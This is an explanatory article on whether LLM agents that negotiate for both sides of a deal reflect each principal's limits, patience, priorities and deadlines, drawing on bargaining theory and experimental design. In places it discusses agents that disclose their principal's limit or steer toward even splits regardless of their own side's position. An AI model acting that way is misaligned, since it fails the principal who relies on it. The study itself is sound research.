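# When one AI model negotiates for both sides: do deals follow each principal's limits, priorities and deadlines?

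## What does it mean for a deal to respond to the people it is made for?

People and firms have begun to hand negotiations to AI agents, programs built on a large language model that take instructions from one side and exchange messages and offers with the other. The other side may well have its own agent, and both agents may be copies of the same model. When one model bargains for both sides, the deal may depend on the two sides, on the model's own tendencies, or on both.

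Suppose the buyer of a used bicycle privately tells one copy of a model to pay at most $200, and the seller privately tells another copy to accept at least $100. The two copies trade a few messages and settle at $150. Each person gets a price $50 better than the worst they would have accepted.

Now suppose the seller's limit is $140 instead of $100, because a neighbour has just offered $140 in cash, and everything else stays the same. The price should presumably go up, since a seller with a better offer in hand has less reason to settle for $150. If the two copies settle at $150 again, the seller's copy has still obeyed its instruction, because $150 is more than $140, but raising the limit had no effect on the price.

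### The principals, their limits and the gain

The person or firm that an agent negotiates for is its *principal*. The term comes from agency law, which sets out the duties people owe to those they act for. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, turns five of these duties into a test for negotiating agents: loyalty, staying within the authority granted, keeping confidences, candour and diligence. An agent can close every deal and still breach all five.

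A principal's *private instructions* are everything the agent has been told that the other side cannot see. In experiments, they are usually in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the conversation starts. They can cover more than a limit. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of a used-car seller who asks $15,000 and tells the agent not to reveal her minimum or that she is keen to sell.

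The most a buyer will pay (*v*) and the least a seller will accept (*c*) are their *walk-away prices*, which economists call reservation prices. A walk-away price follows from what the principal would do if there were no deal, not from a wish or a target. According to Harvard Law School's *Reservation Price*, it guards against two mistakes: accepting a deal worse than that alternative, and rejecting a deal that beats it. When the alternative changes, so does the limit. The textbook *Resolving Disputes* (Folberg, Golann and colleagues, 2010) gives an example from the legal scholar Russell Korobkin. A man who wants to buy a catering business will pay up to $190,000 because an identical one is for sale at that price. If he then finds a similar one for $175,000, his limit drops to $175,000. The neighbour's cash offer likewise changes the bicycle seller's limit, but raises it.

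The prices between the two limits form the *zone of agreement*. For the bicycle it first runs from $100 to $200, and any price inside it leaves both principals better off than no deal. If the seller's limit is above the buyer's, the zone is empty and the agents should walk away. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that wherever the two sides settle inside the zone, at least one of them would have conceded more rather than lose the deal, so if both know the limits, no price is an obvious stopping place. Something other than the limits must therefore determine the price within the zone, and when one model negotiates for both sides, its habits are an obvious candidate.

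The *surplus* is the gain that a deal creates, *v* − *c*, and the price *p* divides it. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, define each side's *surplus share* as the fraction it receives:

- seller's share = (*p* − *c*) / (*v* − *c*)
- buyer's share = (*v* − *p*) / (*v* − *c*)

In the first bicycle deal, the surplus is $100 and a price of $150 gives each side half. If the seller's limit is $140 instead, the surplus is only $60. The same price then gives the seller $10, about 17% of the surplus, and the buyer gets the other 83%.

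### Two copies of one model

A *same-model negotiation* is one in which both agents are separate copies of one language model, each with its own private instructions. Papers often call it self-play. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) distinguishes the model, meaning its architecture and its weights (the numbers fixed by training), from the instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation. The bicycle buyer and seller are different instances of the same model, so their negotiation differs in one important way from a single mind bargaining with itself. The $200 and the $140 are not in the shared weights. Each number appears only in the text that one instance works from, and the other instance can learn it only through the messages they exchange.

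The copies do share every tendency that training put into the weights, including how they price a ten-year-old bicycle, how far above a limit they open, and when they treat a counter-offer as reasonable. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reviews evidence that one model's answers to open-ended prompts tend to resemble each other. If the seller's copy treats $150 as a reasonable price for this bicycle, the buyer's copy quite likely does too. The review also covers evidence that different models give similar answers, so using a different model for each side might reduce the problem without removing it.

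It is realistic to expect one model to negotiate for both sides. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a small number of similar models will probably power many AI agents if current trends continue. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, already mentions Claude negotiating for one person against an agent that may be another instance of Claude.

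Shared habits make the price insensitive to the limits only when those habits do not depend on the instructions. A model could, for example, habitually open well above whatever minimum it has been given and concede slowly. Two copies with that habit would behave very similarly, but their deals would still vary with their principals' limits.

A price can fail to respond to a principal's limit even when both agents follow the rules. Schelling considered a buyer's agent who is authorized to pay no more than $16,000 and wins the negotiation because the seller knows it. The bicycle agents' limits are private, so they can affect the price only through each agent's opening figure, how fast it concedes, and which offers it turns down. For example, the seller's copy might open at $180 because similar bicycles tend to be listed at that price, and the buyer's copy might bid $120 because that seems a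 decent first bid. If they then meet in the middle at $150, neither opening figure came from a principal, and the seller's limit is used only at the end, to check that $150 is high enough. The price would be $150 whether that limit was $100 or $140.

### A default price and a default share

A *default price* is a price the model tends towards regardless of its principals' limits. In the story above, it is $150.

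A *default share* is a division of the surplus that the model tends towards regardless of its principals' circumstances. The most common guess would be an even split. The price still changes with the principals' limits. If the seller's limit rises from $100 to $140, an even split raises the price from $150 to $170. The default share could also be uneven. A model that always left buyers with 60% of the surplus would sell the bicycle for $140 before the rise and $164 after it.

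Neither tendency need be absolute. A price might creep from $150 to $155 when the seller's limit goes up by $40, and then the default price explains most of the outcome but not all of it. The pure versions are easier to compare:

| Buyer's limit | Seller's limit | Surplus | If the price is always $150 | If the surplus is always halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $100 | $100 | Each side gains $50 | $150 |
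| $200 | $140 | $60 | Seller gains $10, buyer gains $50 | $170 |
| $200 | $160 | $40 | Seller loses $10, or there is no deal | $180 |
| $140 | $100 | $40 | Buyer loses $10, or there is no deal | $120 |

The last two rows show the problem with a default price when the limits are unusual. In both, a deal could produce a $40 surplus. But if the price is fixed at $150, either the agents reach no deal and the surplus is lost, or one principal gets a loss-making deal, meaning one that leaves them worse off than no deal. A default share avoids this problem but is harder to produce, because two agents that cannot see each other's limits can halve the surplus only if what they say and offer somehow reveals those limits.

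A default share leaves out everything about the principals except their limits. Time pressure is the clearest example. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, describes an owner who will sell a house for £50,000 or more and a buyer who will pay up to £70,000. If the two are equally impatient, they will quite likely agree on £60,000. If the buyer is desperate for a house and the owner is in no hurry, the price ends up near £69,000, although neither limit has changed. A model with a default share of one half would return £60,000 in both cases, which would look fair but would be a poor result for the patient owner.

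When a deal has several terms, it can fail to reflect each side's priorities in a similar way. Suppose the bicycle's buyer needs it by Friday and doesn't much mind the price, while the seller can hand it over any day and cares about the price. An agent that meets the other side halfway on every term gets both buyer and seller a middling result on the one thing each cares about.

### Why it matters, and why one deal cannot settle it

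Someone who delegates a negotiation gives the agent private information so that the agent can use it. If the price would have been the same without that information, the agent has done no bargaining for its principal beyond checking that the price was allowed. When this is true on both sides, the deal represents neither of them. A default price of $150 may still save two people some haggling if such bicycles sell for about that much. Shops also sell at fixed prices, but their customers see the price and decide whether to pay it.

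An even split is easier to defend, because it treats both limits alike and many people would agree to one in advance if asked. But nobody asked them. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. An agent comes close to representing both parties if it steers towards equal gains regardless of how strong its own principal's position is. That may be fine for a mediator, but it is not what the seller with a cash offer from the neighbour agreed to.

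It is also not enough for the price to move with the seller's limit. If the seller's copy announced that it would take $140, a tough buyer's agent would offer $140 and wait. The price would then match the seller's limit exactly, but the seller would get none of the surplus. The scripted counterparty in Liu's test behaves this way, offering an agent's limit and holding there once the agent has disclosed it. A principal wants their agent to use a higher walk-away price to push the deal in their favour, not just disclose it.

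A principal who sees only their own deal can hardly check any of this. If the limits are $100 and $200, a price of $150 could come from a default price of $150, a default share of one half, or two evenly matched agents that each bargained hard for their principal. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a bag of rice with limits of $1 and $2 and an even split at $1.50. The same three explanations would fit a sale at that price.

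The principals also see less than this, because neither knows the other's limit. A seller with a limit of $140 who gets $150 has done well if the buyer would have paid at most $155, since the seller then takes two thirds of the surplus, but badly if the buyer would have gone to $200. The transcript may not show which is true. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), where Claude agents traded employees' belongings, one copy asked $75 for a folding bicycle, another countered with $55, and they agreed on $65. That price is halfway between the two offers, but it is halfway between the two limits only if the asking price was as far above the seller's limit as the bid was below the buyer's, which the messages alone do not establish. Satisfaction is no better a guide, since participants in the same experiment did not notice when weaker agents got them worse deals. Finding out whether an instruction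 mattered requires running the negotiation again with a different instruction, which a person selling one bicycle cannot do.

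## How far should a deal move when a limit, a priority or a deadline changes?

Rerunning the bicycle negotiation with a different instruction is informative only if we have some idea of how much the deal should change. Bargaining theories differ on this, sometimes by a lot, because they make different assumptions about what each side knows, what each side loses by waiting and what happens if the talks fail. A price that barely moves when the instruction changes can therefore be wrong under one theory and exactly right under another.

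The *response slope*, the quantity to compare, is how far the agreed price moves when one walk-away price moves by one dollar and everything else stays the same. A pure default price does not move with either walk-away price, so both of its slopes are zero.

### The even split

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) assumes two highly rational bargainers who are equally skilled and fully know each other's preferences. It sets conditions that a sensible outcome should meet, rather than modeling offers. No other available deal can be better for both sides, bargainers in symmetrical positions must gain equally, and removing deals they would not have chosen must not change the outcome. Only the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains meets these conditions.

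When price is the only term, that product is (*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*). For the bicycle with limits of $100 and $200, a price of $150 gives 50 × 50 = 2,500, while $140 gives 60 × 40 = 2,400. The product is always largest at the midpoint of the two limits, the *equal-split price* (*v* + *c*)/2, so each response slope is 1/2.

Equal skill is a fairly natural assumption for two copies of one model, though a model could be better at selling than at buying. But each copy's limit is private, so full knowledge is not a natural assumption.

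Other splits work the same way. If the seller always gets a share *s* of the surplus, then

*p* = *c* + *s*(*v* − *c*) = *s*·*v* + (1 − *s*)·*c*

The slope is *s* for the buyer's limit and 1 − *s* for the seller's. The two add up to one, so raising both limits by $20 should raise the price by $20 whatever the share is.

Slopes of 1/2 fit Nash's bargainers and a model with a default share of one half equally well. A test can tell the two apart by changing something that ought to shift the share itself, such as one side's patience, but not by changing the limits.

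### When the limits are private

In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) dropped the assumption of full knowledge. Each side knows its own limit but has only a rough idea of the other's, and each submits one sealed offer. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the price halfway between the two. In the standard example, both limits are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

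A seller who asks for a dollar more gains fifty cents if the deal still goes through, but risks losing a buyer whose bid was only just high enough. The buyer faces the same choice in reverse. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, give the pair of strategies that balances these considerations for both:

- the seller asks 2*c*/3 + 1/4
- the buyer bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12

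The bid reaches the ask only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. The price is halfway between the bid and the ask, at (*v* + *c*)/3 + 1/6, so it moves by 1/3 of any change in *v* or *c*, instead of 1/2.

Suppose both sides of a bicycle sale think that limits for such bicycles are spread evenly from $0 to $300. If the seller's limit is $100 and the buyer's is $200, the ask is about $142, the bid about $158 and the price $150. Raising the seller's limit to $120 raises the price by only $6.67. Raising it to $140 prevents a deal, because the ask rises to about $168 and exceeds the bid, even though a trade would have created a surplus of $60.

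The price formula can also be written as two thirds of the equal-split price plus one third of the middle of the range, so rational bargainers give some weight to what such things usually sell for. A slope below 1/2 is therefore not enough to show that a default price or an opening anchor (a first number that pulls the final price towards itself) influenced the deal. The slopes also don't have to add up to one here, because the bargainers' beliefs about the range stay the same when the limits change.

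The 1/3 figure depends on limits being evenly spread and on each side making one offer and then stopping. Ausubel and colleagues point out that, with probability 7/32, the two offers reveal a gain that is positive but too small for trade under this rule, so both sides have to give up a deal they know would help them. Two chatting agents would presumably keep talking. When the instructions contain no information about the other side's likely limit, the theory gives no definite prediction, because it has to start from each side's beliefs about the other's limit.

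A default price can also be an equilibrium of the same game. Suppose each side names $150 whenever its limit allows and otherwise makes an offer that rules out a deal. Neither agent gains by deviating, because the other will only trade at $150, so two copies of a model with this habit could both keep it. But a fixed price misses some deals that would benefit both sides. With limits spread evenly from $0 to $300, a price of $150 captures 75% of the possible gains on average, against 84% for the strategies above.

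Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed, as Ausubel and colleagues explain, that no voluntary, unsubsidized procedure can secure every worthwhile trade when both limits are private and it is uncertain whether a gain exists. But if every possible seller's limit is below every possible buyer's limit, one fixed price secures every trade. In the rice negotiations that Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran, sellers' limits lay between $1.20 and $2.10 and buyers' between $2.10 and $3.00. Two agents that always settled on $2.10 would have closed every deal while ignoring both limits, so a high deal rate in that kind of experiment is not evidence that prices respond to either side's limit.

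If only one side knows the other's limit, that side should get a favorable price. A seller who knows both limits and can make a final offer should get a price close to the buyer's limit, *v*. The slope of price should then be near 1 for the buyer's limit and near 0 for the seller's own.

### Patience

The even split also assumes that both sides are equally patient. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982), the two sides take turns making offers for as long as they like, and each round of delay reduces the value of a deal. A *discount factor* is the fraction of that value left after one more round. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gain of $50 in the next round is worth $45 now.

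*ECO2030*, a set of graduate lecture slides (Osborne, 2018), works through a simple case, a game that ends after two rounds. Whoever proposes in the second round can take everything, since the other side's only alternative is nothing. The first proposer therefore has to offer the second proposer exactly what waiting would be worth, a share equal to the second proposer's discount factor, and keeps the rest.

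Without a final round, the same comparison runs in both directions. Let *x* be the seller's share when the seller proposes and *y* the buyer's share when the buyer proposes, with discount factors *ds* and *db*. The seller must leave the buyer what the buyer could get by waiting, so 1 − *x* = *db*·*y*. Likewise 1 − *y* = *ds*·*x*. Solving for *x* gives the seller's share when the seller opens. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, write the result as a price:

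*p* = *c* + (*v* − *c*)·(1 − *db*)/(1 − *ds*·*db*)

For the bicycle with limits of $100 and $200:

| Buyer's discount factor | Seller's discount factor | Seller's share | Price | Slope for buyer's limit | Slope for seller's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 52.6% | $152.63 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 93.8% | $193.75 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 15.6% | $115.63 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

Patience can thus move the price by $78 with the limits unchanged. It also changes how much the price responds to each limit. When a patient seller faces a very impatient buyer, raising the seller's limit by $10 adds only about 60 cents to the price, while raising the buyer's limit by $10 adds about $9.40 (a slope of 0.94). Anyone who tested only the seller's limit might wrongly conclude that the price was a default.

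The first proposer has a small advantage, which is why a patient seller gets 93.8% but a patient buyer only 84.4%. This advantage shrinks as rounds get shorter. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) shows that alternating offers lead to the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible. Equally impatient agents that swap offers every few seconds should therefore end up very close to an even split. Any real difference in these agents' patience has to come from their instructions, so it matters how the instructions describe what a principal loses by waiting.

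Rubinstein also considered bargainers who each lose a fixed sum per round instead of a percentage, which leads to a quite different prediction. If delay costs the bicycle's seller $1 a round and the buyer $2, a seller who opens should get the whole surplus, for a price of $200. If the costs are swapped, the seller should get just $1, for a price of $101. Even a tiny difference in cost therefore determines who gets all or nearly all of the surplus. A model that adjusts its price only slightly when told that waiting is expensive may be behaving sensibly, but it isn't following this prediction.

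All of this assumes that each side knows the other's limit and patience. A copy that doesn't reveal that its principal is in a hurry may get a better price than the formula predicts.

### A better offer elsewhere

If the neighbour's offer of $140 in cash is treated as the seller's walk-away price, an even split moves to $170. But the bicycle may still be worth only $100 to the seller. An item's value to its owner is different from what the owner could get for it elsewhere, and the two can affect the price differently.

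Muthoo adds a third party to the sale of a house that is worth £50,000 to its owner and £70,000 to the buyer, where an even split gives a price of £60,000. If the third party makes the owner a fixed offer of £59,000, the price should stay at £60,000, because the owner would rather sell to the buyer for £60,000 than leave for less. If the fixed offer is £63,000, the owner can credibly threaten to leave, so the buyer has to match it but needn't pay more than a penny extra.

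On this account, the neighbour's $140 offer does not raise the price of the bicycle, because the seller was getting $150 anyway. An offer of $160 would raise the price to $160. The response slope is zero until the alternative beats the deal bargaining would have produced, and one after that.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, tested the prediction that an outside offer matters only if the bargainer would actually take it. They compared it with the common practice, which they criticized as naive, of using outside offers in Nash's formula as if they were what each side gets while no deal exists. Their experiment favoured the prediction.

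$170 can still be the right answer if the seller's own valuation has gone up, perhaps because a new job is within cycling distance, or if the talks might collapse by accident. Muthoo supposes that the housing market could pick up at any moment and end the negotiation, leaving the owner with a profit of £3,000 from another sale and the buyer with a gain of £7,000 from another house. Their own deal would add £10,000 to these combined gains, and splitting that evenly puts the price at £58,000. If the owner's fallback profit rises to £8,000, the price rises by half the increase, to £60,500. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky make the general point that the correct no-deal point in Nash's formula depends on whether impatience or the risk of a breakdown pushes the sides to settle.

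The predicted price is less definite when a rival buyer can also bargain. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea study a seller facing two such buyers and find that rational play can lead to several outcomes. If the neighbour could bargain and valued the bicycle at $140, their result would allow any price from $150 to $200 when all parties are very patient.

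Prompts for AI agents often don't distinguish between a limit based on what the item is worth to a party and one based on the party's alternative to the deal. Deng and colleagues give the seller's copy a minimum acceptable price without explaining where it comes from. Miceli-Barone and colleagues use the even split as the benchmark for their bag of rice, but explain its limits by the open market, where the seller would get $1 and the buyer would pay $2. Read literally, those prices are the parties' alternatives, not what the rice is worth to them. If the rice is worth $5 to the buyer and $0.50 to the seller, an even split of the full gain would set the price at $2.75, but the buyer could pay $2 on the open market, so the predicted price is $2.

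A price that doesn't move when a limit changes can therefore be a fault or a correct response, depending on what the agents were told the limit means. Experimenters who expect slopes of 1/2 should tell the agents that the limit is what the item is *worth* to the principal, and should not mention rival offers.

### Priorities

When a deal has several terms, it can be adapted to its principals by changing who gets what, even if the overall balance between them stays roughly the same. Nash's main example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who have nine objects between them and no money. The product of their gains is largest when Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill keeps his box and Jack keeps his hat. Bill gains 12 units by his own measure and Jack gains 5 by his. The theory requires equal gains only when the two can also pay each other money.

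A simpler case has two issues that the sides can divide in any proportion, such as a budget and a block of delivery slots. Suppose the buyer weights the first issue at 0.8 and the second at 0.2, while the seller weights them at 0.3 and 0.7. Splitting both issues evenly gives each side 0.5. The Nash deal gives the buyer all of the first issue and the seller all of the second, which is worth 0.8 to the buyer and 0.7 to the seller.

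If the buyer's weights are reversed, to 0.2 and 0.8, both sides care most about the second issue, but the seller cares relatively more about the first than the buyer does. The Nash deal then gives the seller all of the first issue and the buyer five sevenths of the second. The buyer scores 0.57 and the seller 0.5, barely better than splitting both issues equally, because there is much less to trade. If the agents kept the original division, the buyer would score only 0.2.

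The reversal should thus take the buyer's share of the first issue from everything to nothing. Agents that meet halfway on every term would reach the same deal before and after it. A reversal is a much better test than a small adjustment because the Nash deal doesn't change while the buyer's weight on the first issue falls from 0.8 to 0.5, so an agent is right to keep the same division over that range.

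If the deal includes a price, a priority should affect the price as well as the other terms. Suppose delivering a bicycle by Friday is worth an extra $20 to the buyer and costs the seller $5 in extra effort. The deal should then include Friday delivery, and the price should rise by $12.50, which covers the seller's $5 and splits the remaining $15 equally.

### Deadlines

A deadline differs in kind from impatience. Under a discount factor, every round of delay makes a deal worth less, whereas a principal with a firm Friday deadline may lose nothing by waiting until Thursday and everything by waiting until Saturday. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* therefore treats the two as separate constraints, one that talks must end at some point and another that the goods may lose value in the meantime.

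In Osborne's slides, whoever makes the final proposal gets the whole surplus if both sides know which round is the last and neither loses anything by waiting until then. Discounting reduces this advantage less than one might expect. If the bicycle's seller opens and both discount factors are 0.9, extending the two-round calculation gives the seller 73% of the surplus in a nine-round game, where the seller also makes the last proposal, and 34% in a ten-round game, where the buyer does. The extra round is worth about $39 to the buyer. An experimenter who announces a round limit therefore gives one side an advantage, at least against an opponent who reasons backwards from the end.

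A deadline that only one side has, but both know about, works the same way. If the bicycle's seller is moving abroad on Friday and the buyer knows it, Friday is the buyer's deadline too. The price depends on who can make the last offer before then.

Deadlines have a harsher effect when they are hidden. *Bargaining with Deadlines* (Sandholm and Vulkan, 1999) analyses automated agents that can make offers at any time and do not know each other's deadline. In the only equilibrium outcome, both wait until the earlier deadline arrives, and the agent facing it then concedes everything. If an agent offered a compromise sooner, that would suggest its deadline was close, so the other side would reject the offer and wait for more. In most cases, discount factors and attitudes to risk make no difference to what either side gets.

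The price is predicted to jump only when the order of the two deadlines changes. If the buyer's hidden deadline is Friday, moving the seller's from Tuesday to Wednesday delays the deal by a day and leaves the price at the seller's limit. Moving it to Saturday moves the price to the buyer's limit. An agent told to conceal its principal's deadline may also be hurting the principal, since disclosing the deadline would put the other side under the same time pressure.

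These results depend heavily on both agents keeping track of the time. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (Wittbrodt, 2025) studies bargainers who can lose track of time while choosing between two courses of action, and who can't use money to compensate each other. A bargainer who doesn't know how late it is may rationally reject what is in fact a final offer, which helps explain why so many settlements come just before the deadline. A language model that has lost count of the rounds could plausibly make the same mistake, so researchers testing the last-round prediction should tell both agents at every turn how many rounds remain.

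## How can an experiment separate the principals' influence from the model's defaults?

One deal cannot show whether the principals' limits shaped the price, because very different rules can lead to the same number. As an invented illustration, let *m* be the item's usual market price, and suppose two copies of some model always settle at

*p* = 0.6*m* + 0.2*v* + 0.2*c*

Suppose bicycles like this one usually sell for $150, the buyer's limit is $200 and the seller's is $100. These copies give the market price three times as much weight as either limit, so they settle at 0.6 × $150 + 0.2 × $200 + 0.2 × $100 = $150. An even split between the limits would also give $150, so we can't tell from this deal which rule the copies follow. If the buyer's limit then rises to $260, an even split would give $180, but the copies settle at $162.

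An experimenter has to run the negotiation many times, changing one thing at a time. The table shows the price each of three kinds of model would reach.

| Change | *m* | *v* | *c* | Default at the market price | Equal split | Invented model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $150 | $200 | $100 | $150 | $150 | $150 |
| Buyer's limit | $150 | $260 | $100 | $150 | $180 | $162 |
| Seller's limit | $150 | $200 | $140 | $150 | $170 | $158 |
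| Both limits | $150 | $240 | $140 | $150 | $190 | $166 |
| Market price | $180 | $200 | $100 | $180 | $150 | $168 |

### Changing one thing at a time

It makes sense to start with negotiations in which neither side has a limit. The experimenter tells each copy of the model its role, what the item is and that it should get a good price. The average price over many such negotiations estimates the model's default. Repeating this with several stated market prices shows whether the default follows the market or stays at a fixed number. The estimate is a little rough, because an agent without a limit may well assume one, or may bargain less hard with no limit to protect.

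The next runs change one limit and keep everything else the same. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) did this for buyers, with five budgets from 20% below a product's wholesale price to 20% above its retail price. For a product with a wholesale price of $700 and a retail price of $1,000, the budgets would be $560, $700, $850, $1,000 and $1,200. The seller's agent must not go below wholesale, so only the three highest budgets leave any surplus. Both agents also see the retail price, and a buyer who can get the product for $1,000 in a shop has no reason to pay more, so raising the budget from $1,000 to $1,200 shouldn't raise the price. Even the step from $850 to $1,000 is hard to interpret, because a budget is what the buyer can spend, not what the product is worth to them.

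Moving both limits by the same amount is a cleaner test, because the price should then move by that amount under any fixed split of the surplus. When both limits rise by $40, the invented model raises the price by only $16.

The reverse test keeps the limits fixed and changes what the agents know about the market. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, came close to it with a house sale in which the buyer's limit was always $235,000 and the seller's $225,000. Copies of four small OpenAI models negotiated with and without details of the house and of comparable properties, in six scenarios that varied each side's alternatives and time pressure. With the details, GPT-4.1-mini's median price was between $230,000 and $233,800 in every scenario. Without them, it was always $225,000. The information moved the price by at least half the width of the zone of agreement. Because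 the agents had either all of the details or none, the results don't show how far the price moves per dollar of market price, which an experiment could measure by changing the figures for the comparable houses.

Testing a single pair of limits in the same house sale can't show why the median price is $225,000. The seller's copy may concede all the way to the seller's limit, or the model may have a fixed target of $225,000 for such a house, which is how Shah and colleagues tend to read it. Lowering the seller's limit to $220,000 would distinguish these explanations. Raising it to $228,000 would not, because the old target would then be below the limit and the price could end up at $228,000 under either explanation.

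In the experiments of Deng and colleagues and Bergemann and colleagues, the seller always names the first price, so a price above the midpoint could come from better selling or simply from going first. The experimenter can separate the two by letting each side open half the time. Swapping the agents achieves nothing when they are copies of one model, but the experimenter can swap the strength of their positions. With a market price of $150, the buyer's limit could be $230 and the seller's $130 in one set of talks, and $170 and $70 in its mirror image. An even split gives prices of $180 and $120. A model that leaves sellers with 60% of the surplus gives $190 and $130, and a model that defaults to the market price gives $150 both times. The average of the two prices shows whether the model favours sellers, and the gap between them shows whether the limits matter.

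Because a model can respond differently to the same prompt, each setting needs repeats. Deng and colleagues ran ten talks per setting, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a study of supply contracts, ran 15. Whether that is enough depends on how precise the answer must be. If prices in one setting have a standard deviation of $20 and the experimenter moves a limit by $60, ten talks at each value estimate the slope of price against limit with a standard error of about 0.15. That is nearly as large as the difference between a slope of 1/2 and one of 1/3. A hundred talks at each value reduce the error to about 0.05. However many repeats there are, the experiment also needs a variety of items, because a model may price bicycles sensibly and sofas badly.

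### One equation for all the runs

A regression can then estimate all these effects together:

*p* = *a* + *bv*·*v* + *bc*·*c* + *g*·*m*

Here *bv* and *bc* are the two response slopes, *g* is how far the price moves when the market price rises by a dollar and the limits stay put, and *a* is a constant. The main hypotheses predict different values:

| Where the price comes from | *bv* | *bc* | *g* | *a* |
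|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default at the market price | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Default at one fixed number | 0 | 0 | 0 | that number |
| Equal split | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Default share, with *s* going to the seller | *s* | 1 − *s* | 0 | 0 |
| Sealed offers with private limits | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Invented model | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |

The sealed offers come from Chatterjee and Samuelson's strategies for two sides who expect each other's limits to lie evenly around the market price. These strategies are rational, so a positive *g* does not prove a default. One way to check is to tell both agents both limits, which removes the guesswork, so any remaining *g* needs another explanation. The prompt should also describe the market price as an average of past sales, because a price at which either side could trade today would be an outside offer and ought to influence the deal.

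Even splits can result from a habit of splitting evenly or from hard bargaining between equals. Distinguishing the two requires a second batch of runs in which the principals are unequal, for instance because one is in a hurry. The regression needs separate slopes for each batch because patience should change the slopes.

The experiment also needs limits and market prices that vary independently, which they often don't. Bergemann and colleagues set each seller's limit at 60% to 90% of the item's lowest historical price, and their agents can look up the historical prices. The limit is therefore $60 to $90 for an item with a low of $100, and $600 to $900 for an item with a low of $1,000. If a model ignored the limits and always charged the market price, its prices would still rise almost in step with the sellers' limits across the catalogue. Dividing every price and limit by the item's market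 price largely solves this. The regression then tests whether a limit that is high for an item leads to a price that is high for that item.

Adding the opening offer to the regression can hide a real effect of the principal's limit. If a higher limit leads the seller's agent to open higher, and the higher opening raises the price, then a regression that holds the opening fixed will find little or no effect of the limit. To measure how the opening anchors the price, the experimenter should set the opening instead of letting the agent choose it. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) compared initial prices of $550 and $520 for a camera and found that higher initial prices generally led to higher deal prices.

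Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, combined the two approaches in car sales with ten terms. They redrew both sides' private priorities at random for every negotiation, and the final price followed the first proposed price much more closely than it followed the priorities. Because the priorities were assigned at random, their weak link with the final price is good evidence that they had little influence on it. The link with the first price is less conclusive, since the agents chose that price themselves.

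### A default price can have a slope of one half

Suppose two copies of a model settle at $150 whenever both limits allow it, and otherwise at the limit that rules it out. The buyer's limit is $200, and the experimenter raises the seller's limit in even steps from $100 to $200. The price stays at $150 until the seller's limit reaches that amount, then rises with it dollar for dollar to $200.

An even split also takes the price from $150 to $200 over this range. A straight line fitted to either set of prices has a slope of exactly 1/2, so a regression alone can't distinguish this default from an even split. But when the seller's limit is $150, in the middle of the range, the default price is still $150, while an even split gives $175. The experimenter therefore needs to test several limits between the extremes, and should plot the prices to see whether they stay flat and then rise dollar for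 dollar with the seller's limit.

Theory also predicts this bend if the agents treat the limit as an outside offer, so the bend alone does not show that the model is following a default. To distinguish the two explanations, the experimenter can change what the item is worth to the buyer. The bend should move if it marks a bargained price, but stay near the price from the runs without limits if it marks a default.

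An average can completely hide a model's default price. Suppose three negotiations have limits of $200 and $100, $240 and $140, and $160 and $60, so the midpoints are $150, $190 and $110. A model that always settles at $150 has an average deviation from the midpoint of zero, even though the slope of price against midpoint is also zero. The average deviation that Deng and colleagues report therefore needs to be read alongside something like their plot of the average price for each pair of limits that made a trade worthwhile.

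### Failed deals change the average

Only negotiations that end in a deal have a price, and a limit affects which ones do. Suppose a model's copies arrive at $130, $150 or $170 equally often, whatever the limits, and the seller's copy rejects anything below its minimum. With a minimum of $100, every negotiation succeeds and the average price is $150. With a minimum of $140, the $130 negotiations fail and the average price of the remaining deals is $160. The average rises by $10 because the lowest-priced third of the deals is lost, not because the agents bargain differently.

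The problem is severe when agreement rates differ widely. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, Eom and Khandwekar (2026) had copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash negotiate over the same 12 items in English and Korean, and varied the buyer's persona and the seller's urgency. The copies agreed in 52.5% of the English talks and 77.3% of the Korean ones. On a scale from 0 at the buyer's target to 1 at the seller's, the average price was 0.51 in English and 0.26 in Korean. But only two of the 12 items produced deals under every combination of conditions, so Eom and Khandwekar rightly decline to conclude that Korean gets buyers better prices.

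Restricting the comparison to cases that always end in a deal helps only partly. In one comparison of model pairs, Zhu and colleagues used only the 39 cases that every pair had closed. This judges every pair on the same cases, but probably favours easy ones with plenty of surplus. Leaving out bad deals can also bias the results. Liang and Xu exclude loss-making deals when they analyse what determines the surplus shares, because a share has no clear meaning when one side loses money. This removes more than a third of GPT-4o-mini's deals with itself.

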